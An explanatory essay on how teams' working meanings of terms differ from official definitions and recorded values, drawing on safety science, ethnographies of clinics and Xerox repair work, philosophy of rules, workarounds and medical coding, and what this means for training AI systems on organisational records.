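# When teams use terms differently from official definitions, and AI systems learn from the documents or the records

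## Official definitions, working meanings and recorded values

Organisations write down what many of their terms mean. A hospital has criteria for "sepsis", a subscription business has a rule for who counts as an "active user", and a support desk has a policy on when staff may mark a customer's problem "resolved". These definitions appear in policies, contracts, codebooks (instructions for people who classify cases) and data dictionaries (lists that explain each field in a database). The people who do the work often apply the same terms differently. This causes little trouble while everyone who reads a record knows how the team uses the terms, but it causes more once an organisation builds an AI system, because the system can learn the team's usage only to the extent that the documents or records supplied by developers reflect it.

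The *official definition* of a term is the meaning that an organisation or authority has written down for it. The *working meaning* is the one a team actually applies, and the evidence for it is which uses members accept from each other and which they correct. The *recorded value* is what someone entered in the system for a given case, whichever meaning that person was using. The *public meaning* is the ordinary or textbook sense, which a language model has learned from public text.

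*More Views from Elsewhere* (2017), a set of short accounts by healthcare staff in the air traffic safety magazine *HindSight*, describes a real case. Under hospital rules, the person who requests an X-ray or scan completes and signs the request form. In the operating theatre the surgeon is usually scrubbed and sterile, so the anaesthetist often fills in and signs the form, and the radiographers accept it and go ahead. Radiology managers refused to believe that their own staff allowed this. The signature officially identifies the requester, but in these cases it identifies a colleague who was free to sign, and the recorded value is the anaesthetist's name. An analyst who counted signatures to learn which specialties order the most imaging would attribute surgeons' decisions to anaesthetists.

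### Work as imagined, prescribed, disclosed and done

The gap between a term's written definition and its use is part of a wider gap between how work is meant to be done and how people do it, which specialists in ergonomics and safety have studied for decades. Steven Shorrock, a psychologist and human-factors specialist at the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, traced the history of this wider gap in a 2016 blog post, quoted at length in Hodges' Model's *Fallacies of Work as Imagined* (2019). French ergonomists distinguished *le travail prescrit* (prescribed work) from *le travail réalisé* (work carried out) in 1955, and Shorrock sees an arguable forerunner in 1940s analyses of aircraft accidents and cockpit design.

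The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel gave the distinction its current English names. *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (Hollnagel, 2017) defines *work-as-imagined* as the explicit or implicit assumptions people hold about how work should be done, and *work-as-done* as how people actually do something, in one case or routinely. Someone who plans their own day soon finds out where the plan was wrong and adjusts the plan or the work, but someone who writes a procedure for others to follow, later and elsewhere, doesn't get that feedback. Most official definitions are written for others in this way. Hollnagel also argued that nobody can prescribe work precisely, even in principle, because whoever writes the prescription must also imagine the working conditions. Someone who writes a policy that customers must confirm a fix, for instance, is assuming that customers will write back.

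A study of one small-animal hospital, *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements*, gives some idea of how much practice can differ from written procedures. The hospital's procedures divided giving a drug by infusion into seven tasks. The researchers' model of the process in practice had 43 functions, and phases that the procedures kept separate ran at the same time. Part of the difference comes from the method, since the model also included background functions that a procedure would be unlikely to list.

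Shorrock's scheme has two further varieties of work, which *Exploring how patient involvement is enacted in the Swedish national system* (Petersson, Määttä and colleagues, 2026) credits to Shorrock and Williams. *Work-as-prescribed* is the formal expectation set out in laws, policies, checklists and job descriptions. *Work-as-disclosed* is what people say or write about their work. It can differ from work-as-done for innocent reasons, such as a lack of knowledge about the work or difficulty explaining technical detail, as well as from fear of the consequences (Shorrock, 2020, *Three spaces for work-as-disclosed*). Anyone who asks a team what it means by a term should expect all three problems.

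Scholars draw these lines in different places. Petersson and colleagues studied how patients take part in a Swedish national system for healthcare guidance, using five documents, nine interviews and two observed meetings. They classed the steering documents mainly as work-as-imagined, although their own definition of work-as-prescribed covers policies. *Rethinking learning from incidents in healthcare*, a proposal for how hospitals should review incidents, also classes policies and guidelines as work-as-imagined. Shorrock (2024), in *Work-as-Done, Proxies & Archetypes*, extends the list, describing nine stand-ins for work-as-done, including work-as-measured and work-as-instructed. For the meaning of terms, the most important contrast is between work-as-prescribed, which includes official definitions, and work-as-done, which includes working meanings.

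Recorded values do not fit neatly with either official definitions or working meanings. In *Bridging the Gap between Work-as-Imagined and Work-as-Done*, Deutsch (2017) calls them "work-as-documented". Clinicians write notes to inform colleagues, support billing and have evidence in case of a legal dispute. The accuracy of the notes depends on the writer's skill and memory, how awkward the system is to use, and how long after the event they are written. Deutsch points out that chart audits and administrative databases show work-as-done only through this documentation. A recorded value is therefore only indirect evidence of what happened and of what the team means by its words.

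Hollnagel treats the difference between work as imagined and work as done as a source of information about the conditions under which people work. He calls it misleading to ask which of the two is right. Managers have historically treated the imagined version as right and the actual work as a less effective departure from it.

### How a model acquires a meaning

A *label* is the answer that accompanies an example, such as "cat" for a photograph or "resolved" for a support ticket. TDWI's *What Is Ground Truth?* (2026) describes *training* as a process in which a model takes an input, makes a prediction, compares the prediction with the correct answer and adjusts itself according to the difference, repeating this over many examples. The *ground truth* is the set of labels that developers treat as correct when they train a model and when they later score it.

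Ground truth is less certain than the name suggests. In remote sensing, the term meant information measured directly on the ground rather than interpreted from data gathered at a distance. The position paper *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* sets that sense beside looser ones, including information that developers assume to be true. It favours the view that ground truth is the product of a practice, "ground truthing", in which people decide what the problem is. *Ground truth*, an article by Moore and Toumpanakis on the radiology site Radiopaedia, defines the term as data assumed to be correct, and notes that the assumption sometimes rests on pathology or laboratory results and sometimes on the opinion of experienced radiologists. For an organisation with years of its own data, the cheapest ground truth is usually the recorded values in a field that staff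 have already filled in.

Large language models add two more routes. Developers first *pre-train* such a model on a very large body of text, much of it public, from which it picks up public meanings. An organisation can then adapt the model by *fine-tuning*, which the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as further training of a pre-trained model on data from a particular task or domain. In *retrieval*, which the glossary covers under *retrieval-augmented generation*, a separate search system finds relevant documents for each query and gives them to the model as it answers, without retraining it.

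The meaning a model applies depends partly on how it gets its information. Fine-tuning on past tickets shifts it towards the meaning people used when they wrote them, while retrieval from the policy library supplies the official definition. Without either, the model has only the public meaning. Many systems combine fine-tuning and retrieval, so several meanings of one word can be present at once.

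### A constructed example: 1,000 support tickets

Suppose a support desk has handled 1,000 tickets, and its system records 800 of them as "resolved". Under the desk's policy, "resolved" means that the customer confirmed the fix, and 500 of the 800 meet that definition. Agents closed the other 300 after the customer had been silent for 72 hours. The remaining 200 tickets are still open, with no confirmed fix.

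| Group of tickets | Number | Value in the record | Correct value under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer confirmed the fix | 500 | Resolved | Resolved |
| Customer silent for 72 hours | 300 | Resolved | Not resolved |
| Still open | 200 | Not resolved | Not resolved |

A model that copies the record perfectly scores 100% against the record but 70% against the policy, because it is right on the 500 confirmed tickets and the 200 open ones and wrong on the 300 silent ones. A model that applies the policy perfectly gets the reverse scores because of the same 300 tickets. A manager would get a resolution rate of 80% for the desk from the first model and 50% from the second, and each figure is correct under the definition that model follows.

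A score of 70% doesn't show this, because a model that got 300 tickets wrong at random would score the same. A developer who saw only the score might well collect more data, but ten times as many tickets in the same proportions would not change the score.

High scores can be just as misleading. Two models that each disagree with the record on 100 tickets tie at 90% when scored against it. If all of one model's disagreements come from marking silent tickets unresolved, it scores 80% against the policy. If the other model's all come from marking confirmed tickets unresolved, it scores 60%.

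The public meaning of "resolved" is different again, because in ordinary English a problem is resolved when it has gone away, whether or not anyone wrote in to say so. Suppose the fix had worked for all 500 customers who confirmed it, 200 of the 300 silent customers and none of the customers with open tickets. A model that correctly judged whether each customer's problem had gone away would mark 700 tickets as resolved, yet it would score only 90% against the record and 80% against the policy.

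### Telling a working meaning from error, vagueness, change and deceit

The mismatch in the 300 tickets could have arisen even if the desk has no working meaning of its own. Agents may have clicked the wrong menu item. The policy might be vague, requiring only that the customer be "satisfied", so that each agent guesses. The policy may have allowed closure after silence until last March, in which case the older entries were correct when agents made them. Or agents may have known that the problems persisted and marked them resolved anyway to meet a target.

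Three tests help separate these explanations. They follow from the definition of a working meaning as something that a team maintains among its members. The correction test is whether competent colleagues who see the entry object to it. The stability test is whether different people treat the same kind of case the same way over time. The reliance test is whether later decisions depend on the entry, especially decisions by people who know how the team makes such entries.

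| What lies behind the entry | Do competent colleagues correct it? | Is it stable? | Do later decisions rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working meaning | No; they correct departures from it | Yes, across people and over time | Yes, including decisions by people who know the usage |
| Clerical error | Yes, once they notice it | Usually not | Only until someone notices |
| Vague term | They disagree about whether to | No; it varies with the person | Seldom; people look at the case itself |
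| Changed definition | Only in entries made after the change | Yes, on either side of a date | Yes, under the version in force at the time |
| Deliberate falsehood | Rarely in the open | Often | Outsiders rely on it, insiders do not |

Suppose a new agent at the example desk leaves a silent ticket open for a week, and a colleague tells the agent to close it. Staff on every shift give the same instruction. The planner who sets next week's staffing from the number of open tickets knows about the 72 hours and counts on them. This shared understanding is a working meaning, regardless of the official policy.

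No single test is enough. An error can be stable, because a badly chosen default in a form can put the same wrong value into thousands of records. A shared habit can also be a mistake. In HindSight's collection, Ken Spearpoint, an emeritus consultant nurse, describes how clinicians who resuscitate patients almost always push too much air into the lungs, despite guidelines and widespread training. When asked directly, anaesthetists know that this harms patients, but they do not intend it or notice it while it is happening. The practice is common and has lasted, but it fails the correction test because the people who do it would correct it if they noticed it.

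Changes over time are hard to handle because only some, such as policy revisions, come with a date. In the book *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook called the undated kind practical drift, "the slow uncoupling of practice from procedure". Shorrock quotes the phrase in a HindSight editorial (2020) and warns that without attention to everyday work, people tend to miss such changes until something goes visibly wrong. Drift can end in a new working meaning, and for a while the same column will contain both old and new usage. The document may also be out of date. Carl Horsley, an intensive care doctor, reported in HindSight's collection that 28% of the 2,184 policies, procedures and guidelines in one organisation were out of date, and that nearly 19% of them had been opened fewer than five times, including by their authors. In *Whose Work is it Anyway?*, Shorrock (2019) calls prescriptions that nobody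 follows "defunct". The stability test therefore needs dates for both the entries and the definition.

Deceit is the hardest to detect from records, since a competent liar is consistent and colleagues may keep quiet. Shorrock's catalogue includes a pattern called "P.R. and subterfuge", in which people's accounts of their work differ from what they do. The surgeon Craig McIlhenny gives an example in HindSight's collection, where a theatre team works around an impractical laser safety policy, then assures the visiting laser protection supervisor that everyone follows the rules to the letter. But concealment alone does not prove a falsehood. Shorrock lists a separate pattern, "taboo", for work that people do and prefer not to mention, and a team can have a settled working meaning that it would rather not explain to head office. Someone who makes a deceitful entry relies on the reader taking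 the word in its official sense and knows the entry is untrue in that sense, whereas an agent who closes a silent ticket under the 72-hour habit believes the entry is right.

Two cases from HindSight's collection are harder to classify. One concerns the form clinicians use to record that resuscitation should not be attempted if a patient's heart stops. Officially, the form covers only resuscitation. An anonymous anaesthetist reports that some clinicians believe their colleagues read it as an order not to treat the patient at all. The correction test gives a split result, since those clinicians clearly think the wider reading is wrong. On stability, the account gives only an impression, with no count of how often the wider reading occurs. On the reliance test, even clinicians who reject the wider reading make decisions around it. Some patients who would not benefit from resuscitation do not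 get a form because their doctors fear how others will read it, and these patients then go through futile resuscitation when their hearts stop. The wider reading is probably a working meaning for some staff and not for others. It distorts the records in both directions, because a form may lead to less care than its author intended, and a missing form does not show that anyone thought resuscitation worthwhile.

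The other case is the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist, which British hospitals must complete for every operation. According to the consultant anaesthetist Alastair Williamson, staff appear to use it for every patient, but teams differ in how they use it and how much they value it, and at worst it becomes a box-ticking exercise. Managers assume that the checks happen every time. In a team where the tick has become a formality, nobody corrects it and its use is stable. But a surgeon on that team who needs to know whether the patient's allergies have been confirmed will presumably ask rather than look at the tick. If so, the tick fails the reliance test among people who know how it was made and passes only among those who don't, which makes it closer to a falsehood than to a working meaning. If the team told its managers that the tick means "we have filled in the form",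 it would be closer to a working meaning again. The recorded value would be the same in both cases, so a model trained on the ticks could not distinguish a team that had told its managers from one that had not.

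## What ethnographers found when they compared work with its written description

A person has to know how the team uses such a tick to read it correctly, which the form does not explain. Ethnographers, who study groups by observing their members at length, have described the same difficulty in clinics and repair work since the 1960s. The most detailed account comes from sociologists who tried to use a clinic's records as data and found that much of what they wanted was missing.

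### Garfinkel's clinic folders

Harold Garfinkel, a sociologist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), founded ethnomethodology, the study of the methods people use to make sense of everyday situations. His *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten* (Garfinkel, 2000), the German translation of a chapter first published in English in 1967, describes a study of UCLA's psychiatric outpatient clinic. The researchers wanted to know how the clinic chose which applicants to treat. They planned to follow every applicant through intake, psychiatric examination and treatment, and to see who dropped out at each stage. They took their information from application forms and patients' folders, and added their own form to each folder for staff to log every contact with the patient.

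The team expected closely supervised coders to find the answers in the folders. After a first attempt, they decided they needed research assistants with sociology degrees. They allowed these assistants to draw inferences and encouraged them to search hard. Even so, the results across 661 cases were very uneven.

| Item | Read directly from the folder (%) | Inferred (%) | No information (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
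| Sex | 99.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Age | 91.2 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Occupation | 39.0 | 5.4 | 55.6 |
| Whether the applicant came to the intake interview | 97.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Decision of the intake conference | 72.0 | 20.0 | 8.0 |
| Whether that conference was planned or improvised | 9.6 | 45.8 | 44.6 |
| Psychiatric diagnosis | 82.8 | 0 | 17.2 |
| Motivation for therapy | 28.4 | 39.6 | 32.0 |

Researchers studying how applicants were selected would want to know how motivated each one seemed, but the coders could read this directly from the records in little more than a quarter of cases. They gave up on coding other items, including income, the type of treatment recommended and the number of missed appointments.

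After a year, Garfinkel concluded that nobody inside or outside the clinic was likely to get the information the team had been looking for. The same faults appeared in one clinic after another and persisted despite attempts to correct them, which carelessness alone would not explain. Garfinkel regarded them as normal troubles because they arose from staff following what they believed was the right way to work.

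Some of the troubles arose from the time and effort needed to collect information. Staff could estimate a patient's age and sex at a glance, but taking a work history used up interview time. Staff also had to collect information for purposes that nobody could yet name, and those with more pressing duties found informal ways of reporting that suited them but kept management misinformed.

The forms caused trouble even for staff who took them seriously. Suppose a form allows only "yes" or "no", and the clinician knows that either answer would misrepresent the case. A note in the margin might help, but this happens with so many questions and patients that the notes would never end. A clinician who wants to be helpful therefore picks an answer and knowingly distorts the case. The meaning of an entry can also shift, because staff interpret the form's terms in light of how the clinic currently works.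 Garfinkel observed that any change in policy, personnel or procedure could alter what the terms meant without any change to the form's wording.

Garfinkel thought stricter management would not solve the problem, because the people who kept the folders and the people who wanted data from them needed different things. A researcher gives a folder an *actuarial* reading, treating it as a statistical record that ought to be complete and clear. Clinicians could give it a *contractual* reading, treating it as material they could use to show, if asked, that the clinic and the patient had dealt with each other properly. Under this implicit contract, patients give up much of their usual say over what is good for them, and in return the clinic owes them proper care and must be able to demonstrate it.

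Staff could not know in advance who would ask questions or what they would ask about. The clinic had to maintain its standing with the university, the courts, the state government and other medical specialties. *The Settings and Procedure of the Study* (Bittner, 2013), a chapter from the 1961 dissertation of Garfinkel's collaborator Egon Bittner, notes that the clinic came under a state department while the staff of a psychiatry department controlled its activities. Clinicians therefore gathered pieces that a colleague could later assemble into an account of a properly handled case, whatever the question turned out to be. Explicit statements with one fixed meaning would have limited what that colleague could do with them, which is the "good" reason for the "bad" records.

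Garfinkel contrasted the clinic folders with a record of instalment payments. A payment record has a standard vocabulary and rules for compiling it, so anyone who has learned the rules can read it as well as someone involved in the transaction. If the stated balance does not match the earlier balance adjusted for later deposits and withdrawals, something is missing. A clinic folder cannot be checked this way. When two notes agree, the later one may repeat the earlier one or confirm it, and only a reader who knows something about the case can tell which. An analyst who removes duplicates from clinic notes as if they were ledger entries could delete a second clinician's agreement with the first.

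The notes resembled remarks in a conversation among people who already know what the talk is about. To understand them, a clinician needed to know about the patient, the colleagues who wrote them, the history they shared and how the clinic worked, including how its staff read records. Clinicians expected this knowledge of each other, so they had no reason to write it down. The same note could bear on one question today and another next year, depending on the reader's purpose, and Garfinkel held that its meaning depended on the circumstances in which it was read as well as written. An outsider who takes the words literally therefore misreads them, and a model trained on the folders alone is in the same position.

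The table shows that the information was missing, but the contractual explanation is an interpretation, and the effort of collecting the information could alone account for much of the pattern. Occupation and education take longer to ask about than sex. Effort is a weaker explanation for why so few folders showed whether an intake conference was planned or improvised, since one word would have been enough. A clinic that may have to defend its decisions has little to gain from writing "improvised". But half the folders also failed to identify who was responsible for the conference, and the contractual explanation is hard to test here because it fits either outcome. Staff might include a name to show that a responsible person had decided, or leave it out to keep their options open. Garfinkel also gave no figures for the other clinics.

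"Good" reasons need not be good for patients or for anyone else who depends on the record. The psychologist Ginsberg, who cited Garfinkel's chapter, described distortions in records as short-sighted adaptations to the conditions providers work in. Ginsberg wanted providers to take a longer view of what they write, and payers and accrediting bodies to anticipate how their demands for data affect the records. On this view, the folders are a reasonable response to bad incentives, and different incentives might produce better folders. Garfinkel was less hopeful, because the clinic's survival depended on justifying its treatment of patients, while research could wait.

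### Plans, manuals and photocopiers

Unlike clinicians' notes, plans and manuals are written before the work they describe. In the 1980s, researchers at the photocopier company Xerox found that these documents also depended on knowledge they did not contain.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, filmed people working in pairs to operate a large photocopier with a computerised help system. The system drew up a plan from what users told it about the job, then gave them instructions one step at a time. It could detect changes in the machine, such as a pressed button or an open cover, but not what the users said to each other or where they were looking. If someone did the wrong thing but left the machine in a state that fitted the plan, the system moved on to the next instruction.

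Suchman concluded that plans are resources for action but do not determine it in detail. A canoeist about to run rapids may study the water and choose a route, but once in the current has to respond to it with skill. The plan still helps by putting the canoeist in a better position to use that skill. In *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, Li and Zhao (2026) place this argument at the start of a line of research that they think explains many failures of AI systems in organisations. They argue that these systems often receive only the procedure, while people in the organisation also rely on its exceptions and on judgements they make on the spot.

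Julian Orr, another researcher at the Palo Alto centre, accompanied the technicians who repaired Xerox's machines. The company supplied step-by-step guides to diagnosis, but new faults kept appearing that the guides did not cover. In one case Orr described, a copier's error codes did not fit the machine's behaviour, and a technician and a specialist told each other stories about earlier faults until they had worked out what was wrong. Technicians exchanged such "war stories" all the time. The stories preserved cases that the official documentation lacked, and someone who knew them could interpret an error code differently from the manual. A database of codes and replaced parts would leave out the reasoning that connected a code to a repair.

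Brown and Duguid (1991), in *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice*, built a general theory on Orr's study. They used *canonical practice* for work as an organisation formally describes it, and *noncanonical practice* for the ways of working that those descriptions leave out. Canonical practice corresponds closely to work-as-prescribed. They argued that the ways people actually work usually differ fundamentally from manuals, training programmes, organisation charts and job descriptions, yet organisations tend to rely on these to understand or improve work. They added that people often find and pass on solutions to new problems through the unofficial part of the work, so an organisation that enforces its manual more strictly may lose some of its ability to repair things.

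The evidence is limited for the claim that these descriptions "usually" differ fundamentally from the work. Brown and Duguid examined only one ethnography in depth, and it was about technicians who repair broken machines. Repair work is especially likely to involve problems that the manual doesn't cover. A study of the same technicians doing scheduled maintenance might have found that they mostly followed the guide. The three bodies of work are also less independent than they look, since Suchman, Orr and John Seely Brown all worked at the same research centre. Together they provide strong evidence that manuals for diagnosing faults are incomplete, but they do not show how far official descriptions of ordinary office work differ from practice.

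### Routines, classifications and nurses' notes

Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland, who study organisations, later proposed a way to describe routines, or work that looks the same from week to week. They distinguished the *ostensive* side of a routine, the general idea of it (how we hire people, for example), from the *performative* side, what particular people do on a particular occasion. Li and Zhao describe the distinction as a warning against treating the summary of the work as the work itself. A written procedure is separate from both, because the general idea that staff share may not match the document.

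Each performance can also change the general idea. If agents at the support desk from the earlier example start closing tickets after 60 hours of silence when they are busy, and nobody objects, everyone may come to understand the habit as 60 hours. This is one way the practical drift that Snook described could happen without anyone deciding on it. Anyone who writes down a working meaning therefore records it only as it stood at the time.

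Thomas Herrmann (2026) similarly argues in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* that management's regulations take effect only as far as they become part of everyday practice. People mostly follow conventions, which are patterns of behaviour that develop gradually and that members of a group expect of one another because the patterns have worked. An official definition can become a convention in this way, and the team then uses the term as officially defined.

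Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied what happens when people use a classification. In one of their cases, nursing researchers in Iowa drew up a standard list of the things nurses do, so that hospital information systems could include them. Much of nursing had been nearly invisible in those systems, especially *articulation work*, the coordination and small adjustments that keep other people's tasks on course. A standard list could win recognition for this work, but it could also help managers control it, so the designers had reasons to leave some of the work vague. A category in such a list therefore depends partly on negotiation over how much outsiders should see.

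In *Recordkeeping Practices of Nurses in Hospitals*, Ngin found that staff nurses kept administrative and clinical records. Most of the administrative records became part of the patient's medical record, but most of the clinical ones did not, even though nurses found them more useful in their practice. A developer who trained a model on the complete medical record would still lack most of the notes that nurses relied on.

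*The Multiple Bodies of the Medical Record* argues that the record also helps shape both the patient's body and the clinic. A new field on a form can lead staff to ask a question they did not ask before. Over time, an official category that described a practice badly may change that practice.

### Why a written rule cannot settle all its own applications

The ethnographies show that many written descriptions were incomplete. A philosophical argument, usually associated with Ludwig Wittgenstein, holds that no amount of extra writing could have made them complete. It runs as follows:

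1. A written rule has a limited number of words, and people may have to apply it to cases that its author never considered.
2. To apply the rule to a case, someone has to take its words in one way and not another.
3. If a further rule tells them how to take the words, that rule consists of words as well, and someone has to take those in one way and not another.
4. An endless series of such rules would never produce a decision, yet people apply rules all the time and often agree on the result.
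5. At some point, therefore, people must apply a rule without consulting another one, and their agreement must rest partly on shared training and on the habit of correcting each other.

The support desk's policy illustrates the middle steps. "Resolved" means that the customer confirmed the fix, but an agent has to decide whether "Thanks, I'll try it tonight" counts as confirmation. The desk can add a rule that the customer must try the fix before confirming it, but an agent then has to decide whether "Seems fine so far" counts. A third rule might require a clear statement that the problem is gone, and an agent would still have to judge which statements are clear.

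Wittgenstein's own example was a pupil who learns to add two, continues correctly up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004 and 1,008. The pupil believes that this is going on in the same way. These answers are compatible with everything the teacher has said and every example so far, and the pupil could misunderstand any further explanation in the same way. Nobody seriously doubts how to add two. Wittgenstein argued that this certainty comes from a grasp of the rule that we show in what we do, and that a further interpretation could not supply it.

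The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave more practical reasons for the claim about unforeseen cases. *Documents and professional practice* (Heath and Luff, 2009), a chapter on clinical records, opens with his passage on the two handicaps of anyone who tries to regulate conduct in advance by general standards. The first is relative ignorance of fact, since nobody can foresee every combination of circumstances. The second, which follows from the first, is that our aims are unsettled until an unforeseen case forces us to choose between them. Whoever wrote the desk's policy, for example, may never have decided whether its purpose was to protect customers or to keep the queue short.

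Garfinkel saw something similar in the coding of the clinic's folders. Coders who had explicit instructions still had to decide whether a folder fitted a category, and they drew on what they already knew about how the clinic worked, which the coding was supposed to reveal. Robert Schmidt's *The Outcome Comes Before the Decision* recounts a study by Garfinkel and Saul Mendlovitz in which jurors found it hard to apply a legal rule to a set of facts even when both were clear. The jurors pieced together a version of events by everyday methods, and settled the grounds for their decision after they had reached it. They are weaker evidence than coders of how hard rules are to apply, because they are newcomers who serve together briefly, and people with years of shared training might apply the same rule with less trouble. The finding about grounds is more worrying for anyone who wants to learn from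 written reasons, because a tidy justification in a file may not describe how the decision was made.

One objection is that the step about further rules makes the problem look far more common than it is. Hart himself held that general terms have a core of settled cases. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers an ordinary car, while a toy car or roller skates may be open to argument. This is right, and a defender of the argument can accept it, because people agree about the car as a result of learning the word in the same way. But if nearly all the cases that a team meets belong to the core, a definition that is incomplete in principle may cause almost no trouble in practice.

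A program applies a rule without interpreting it, so people have to make the judgements beforehand. If the desk's software marks a ticket "resolved" 72 hours after the customer's last message, someone had to decide whether an out-of-office reply counts as a message from the customer, and whether the clock should run over a public holiday. Automating the rule makes the treatment of cases uniform, which is often worth having, but it does not ensure that cases are treated as people intended.

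### Checklists, measurements and statutes

Some written rules work very well despite being incomplete, because their users already know what the rules leave out. A pilot's checklist may just say "landing gear down", without explaining how to lower the gear or check that it has locked, because everyone who uses the list has learned both. The list keeps skilled people from forgetting a step, but it would be much less useful to a passenger. The surgical checklist discussed earlier also depends on what its users already know.

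Standardised measurement depends partly on shared practice, though it seems a harder case for the argument because strangers in different countries can measure the same thing and agree. A blood pressure protocol specifies a period of rest, a cuff of the right size and an arm supported at heart level. This wording removes a good deal of variation, but agreement also depends on calibrated instruments and on training in which someone corrects a badly placed cuff. The practice has spread so widely that newcomers can learn it almost anywhere, and people far from the clinic can understand its records.

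Garfinkel's example of the payment record shows that an outsider can understand some records without an insider's help. Payments suit a written rule because they come in exact amounts and both parties have a reason to dispute a wrong entry. Neither is true of "motivation for therapy". How much a reader needs to know about a team before trusting its records therefore varies from field to field, even within one database.

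Statutes range from nearly mechanical to very open. A minimum voting age of 18 leaves little to argue about where the state registers births, but people can disagree widely about what a duty to take "reasonable care" requires. Legal systems handle open wording by giving courts the authority to decide what it means, and later courts can follow those decisions. Each judgment must itself be applied by someone, but it settles the current dispute and narrows the next one. An organisation can do something similar by appointing a person to rule on difficult uses of a term and keeping the rulings where staff can find them.

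The argument proves that written definitions are incomplete, but it does not show how much that matters for a particular term, or that a team's local usage is right. A shared practice can be harmful or contradict a clear rule. The desk's policy does not define every possible confirmation, but it clearly excludes 72 hours of silence. Agents who close silent tickets are therefore departing from the policy. They can't defend this by saying that all rules need interpretation, because the policy is clear on this point. They would need another justification, for example that most silent customers have no further problem.

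Writing more down can still help. Li and Zhao discuss a customer-service rule that staff should empathise with an upset customer before discussing a solution. The rule fails with a customer who wants to know the amount of a refund and finds repeated sympathy aggravating. They propose recording the failure, identifying what made the difference (whether the customer needed acknowledgement or a concrete remedy) and adding that to the rule. Someone still has to judge what each customer needs. But "complex cases go to a human" can then become an instruction to hand over the conversation when the system cannot reliably determine what the customer needs, and the person who takes over knows what to decide.

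## Why working meanings arise and persist

The support desk's agents close silent tickets against a clear policy, so gaps in the written rules do not explain the practice. Studies of hospitals, offices and call centres suggest that people depart from procedures to get past obstacles to their work, and that what they enter in the system changes as a result. A deliberate departure of this kind from a prescribed procedure or system use is called a *workaround*.

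### Workarounds, mistakes and permitted choices

Les Gasser studied how people integrated computing into routine work in the 1980s. *A chronology of definitions*, a chapter of an online book on workarounds, explains that Gasser used the term *resource slip* for a situation in which people have too little of the time, money, attention or technology a task needs, or have the wrong kind. They can respond by fitting (adjusting the computing or the work), augmenting (doing extra work to make up the difference) or working around. Gasser defined working around as intentionally using computing in ways its designers did not intend, or avoiding it and doing the work by other means.

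*Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) retells one of Gasser's cases. Engineering analysts knew from experience that their software gave wrong answers for pipes carrying hot fluids, so they entered temperature coefficients as though the pipes would run cold. Anyone who later read their input as a description of the plant would have concluded that those pipes ran cold.

Alter's definition, based on a review of more than 300 articles, is wider than Gasser's. It covers any goal-driven change to an existing way of working that helps people overcome, bypass or lessen what they see as an obstacle. The obstacle may be a software fault, an established practice or a manager's expectation, and the goal may be personal. Workarounds in this sense range from entirely ethical to fraudulent. Gasser's narrower definition is more useful for studying records, because it keeps deceit separate. One of Alter's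 examples is a field technician who enters the code for "customer error" to avoid blame for their own mistake the month before. Alter calls this simply lying, and the accurate code was available.

A workaround is also intentional, so a nurse who scans the wrong packet by accident has made an error, not a workaround. A saboteur acts intentionally too, but wants the work to fail. Permitted discretion differs from a workaround because it stays within the rules. For example, ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, lets a doctor record the same unexplained bowel complaint as irritable bowel syndrome or under mental disorders (Pohontsch, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2018, *Coding of medically unexplained symptoms and somatoform disorders by general practitioners*). A doctor who prefers the bowel code breaks no rule, but an analyst counting mental disorders will get a lower number.

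Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019), in *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, found that studies had applied the word "workaround" to different things, which is a reason for caution when comparing how many workarounds each study counted.

One person's workaround becomes part of a working meaning when colleagues accept it and read the resulting entries accordingly. Alter cites a company system that could not issue a purchase order for zero dollars, so staff entered five dollars whenever a vendor supplied something free. A buyer who knows this reads a five-dollar order as free goods, while an accountant elsewhere in the company, unaware of the practice, sees a very cheap purchase. The buyer would presumably also correct a new colleague who entered one dollar.

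### What different obstacles do to an entry

The five-dollar order resulted from a missing category, also a common complaint in medicine. Cresswell, Morrison and colleagues (2012), in *There Are Too Many, but Never Enough*, studied how British health workers code depression. They conducted 28 interviews and a focus group with clinical coders, and one researcher spent two hours practising on fictional patients. Clinicians often picked the closest code because none was accurate. One academic general practitioner complained that the list had too many codes and still lacked one for the patient in the room. When people use a code this way, it covers similar cases that have no code as well as its official ones. Sometimes a whole field is missing, so staff use another. In a case Alter quotes, a user entered credit card payments in a field for statistical codes, which left two kinds of information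 in one column.

When payment depends on a code, the code a doctor records may not match the patient's condition. In Germany, a GP must enter a diagnosis code for every consultation before the statutory health insurance will pay. Pohontsch and colleagues wanted to know why GPs so rarely use the codes for somatoform disorders, in which patients have bodily symptoms that no physical disease sufficiently explains. Up to a fifth of GPs' patients have such symptoms. The researchers invited 1,000 GPs in and around Hamburg, and 35 took part in five focus groups. Another seven, from a national congress, had joined a pilot group, bringing the total to 42. Each group spent about two hours discussing a patient based on an altered real case, including what they would do and how they would document it, and then coding in general.

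Almost all the doctors said they used the official codes only to get paid. They recorded what they needed for treatment in their own words in their own files. One described writing a private note saying that no physical cause remained and the problem might be psychological. Another said that doctors might enter ten codes that vaguely described the symptoms and record the main problem only in their private notes.

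Some doctors used a mental disorder code only if they planned to refer the patient for psychotherapy or wanted to bill for a longer conversation. Otherwise they entered back pain or headaches, even when a mental disorder code would have fitted. For these doctors the code indicates a service as much as an illness, so a model trained to predict it would partly learn which patients doctors refer.

Pohontsch and colleagues cite a comparison by Erler and colleagues in which German billing data under-reported psychosocial reasons for consultations relative to the doctors' own files, but seemed to over-report mental health diagnoses. Adding mental disorders to the billing data on the assumption that they contain too few would therefore make part of the data worse.

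The German doctors also chose codes to protect patients. They believed that a psychiatric diagnosis could bring stigma and trouble with health, disability or life insurance. One said a code for depression could stop a privately insured patient from changing insurer for five years. Doctors could choose "adjustment disorder", which sounds temporary, over depression, and they thought patients accepted fibromyalgia more easily than a psychological label. GPs in the British study had similar worries about insurance reports and occupational health checks. Patients with a milder condition and patients with a cautious doctor can therefore have the same code, and someone reading only that field can't distinguish them.

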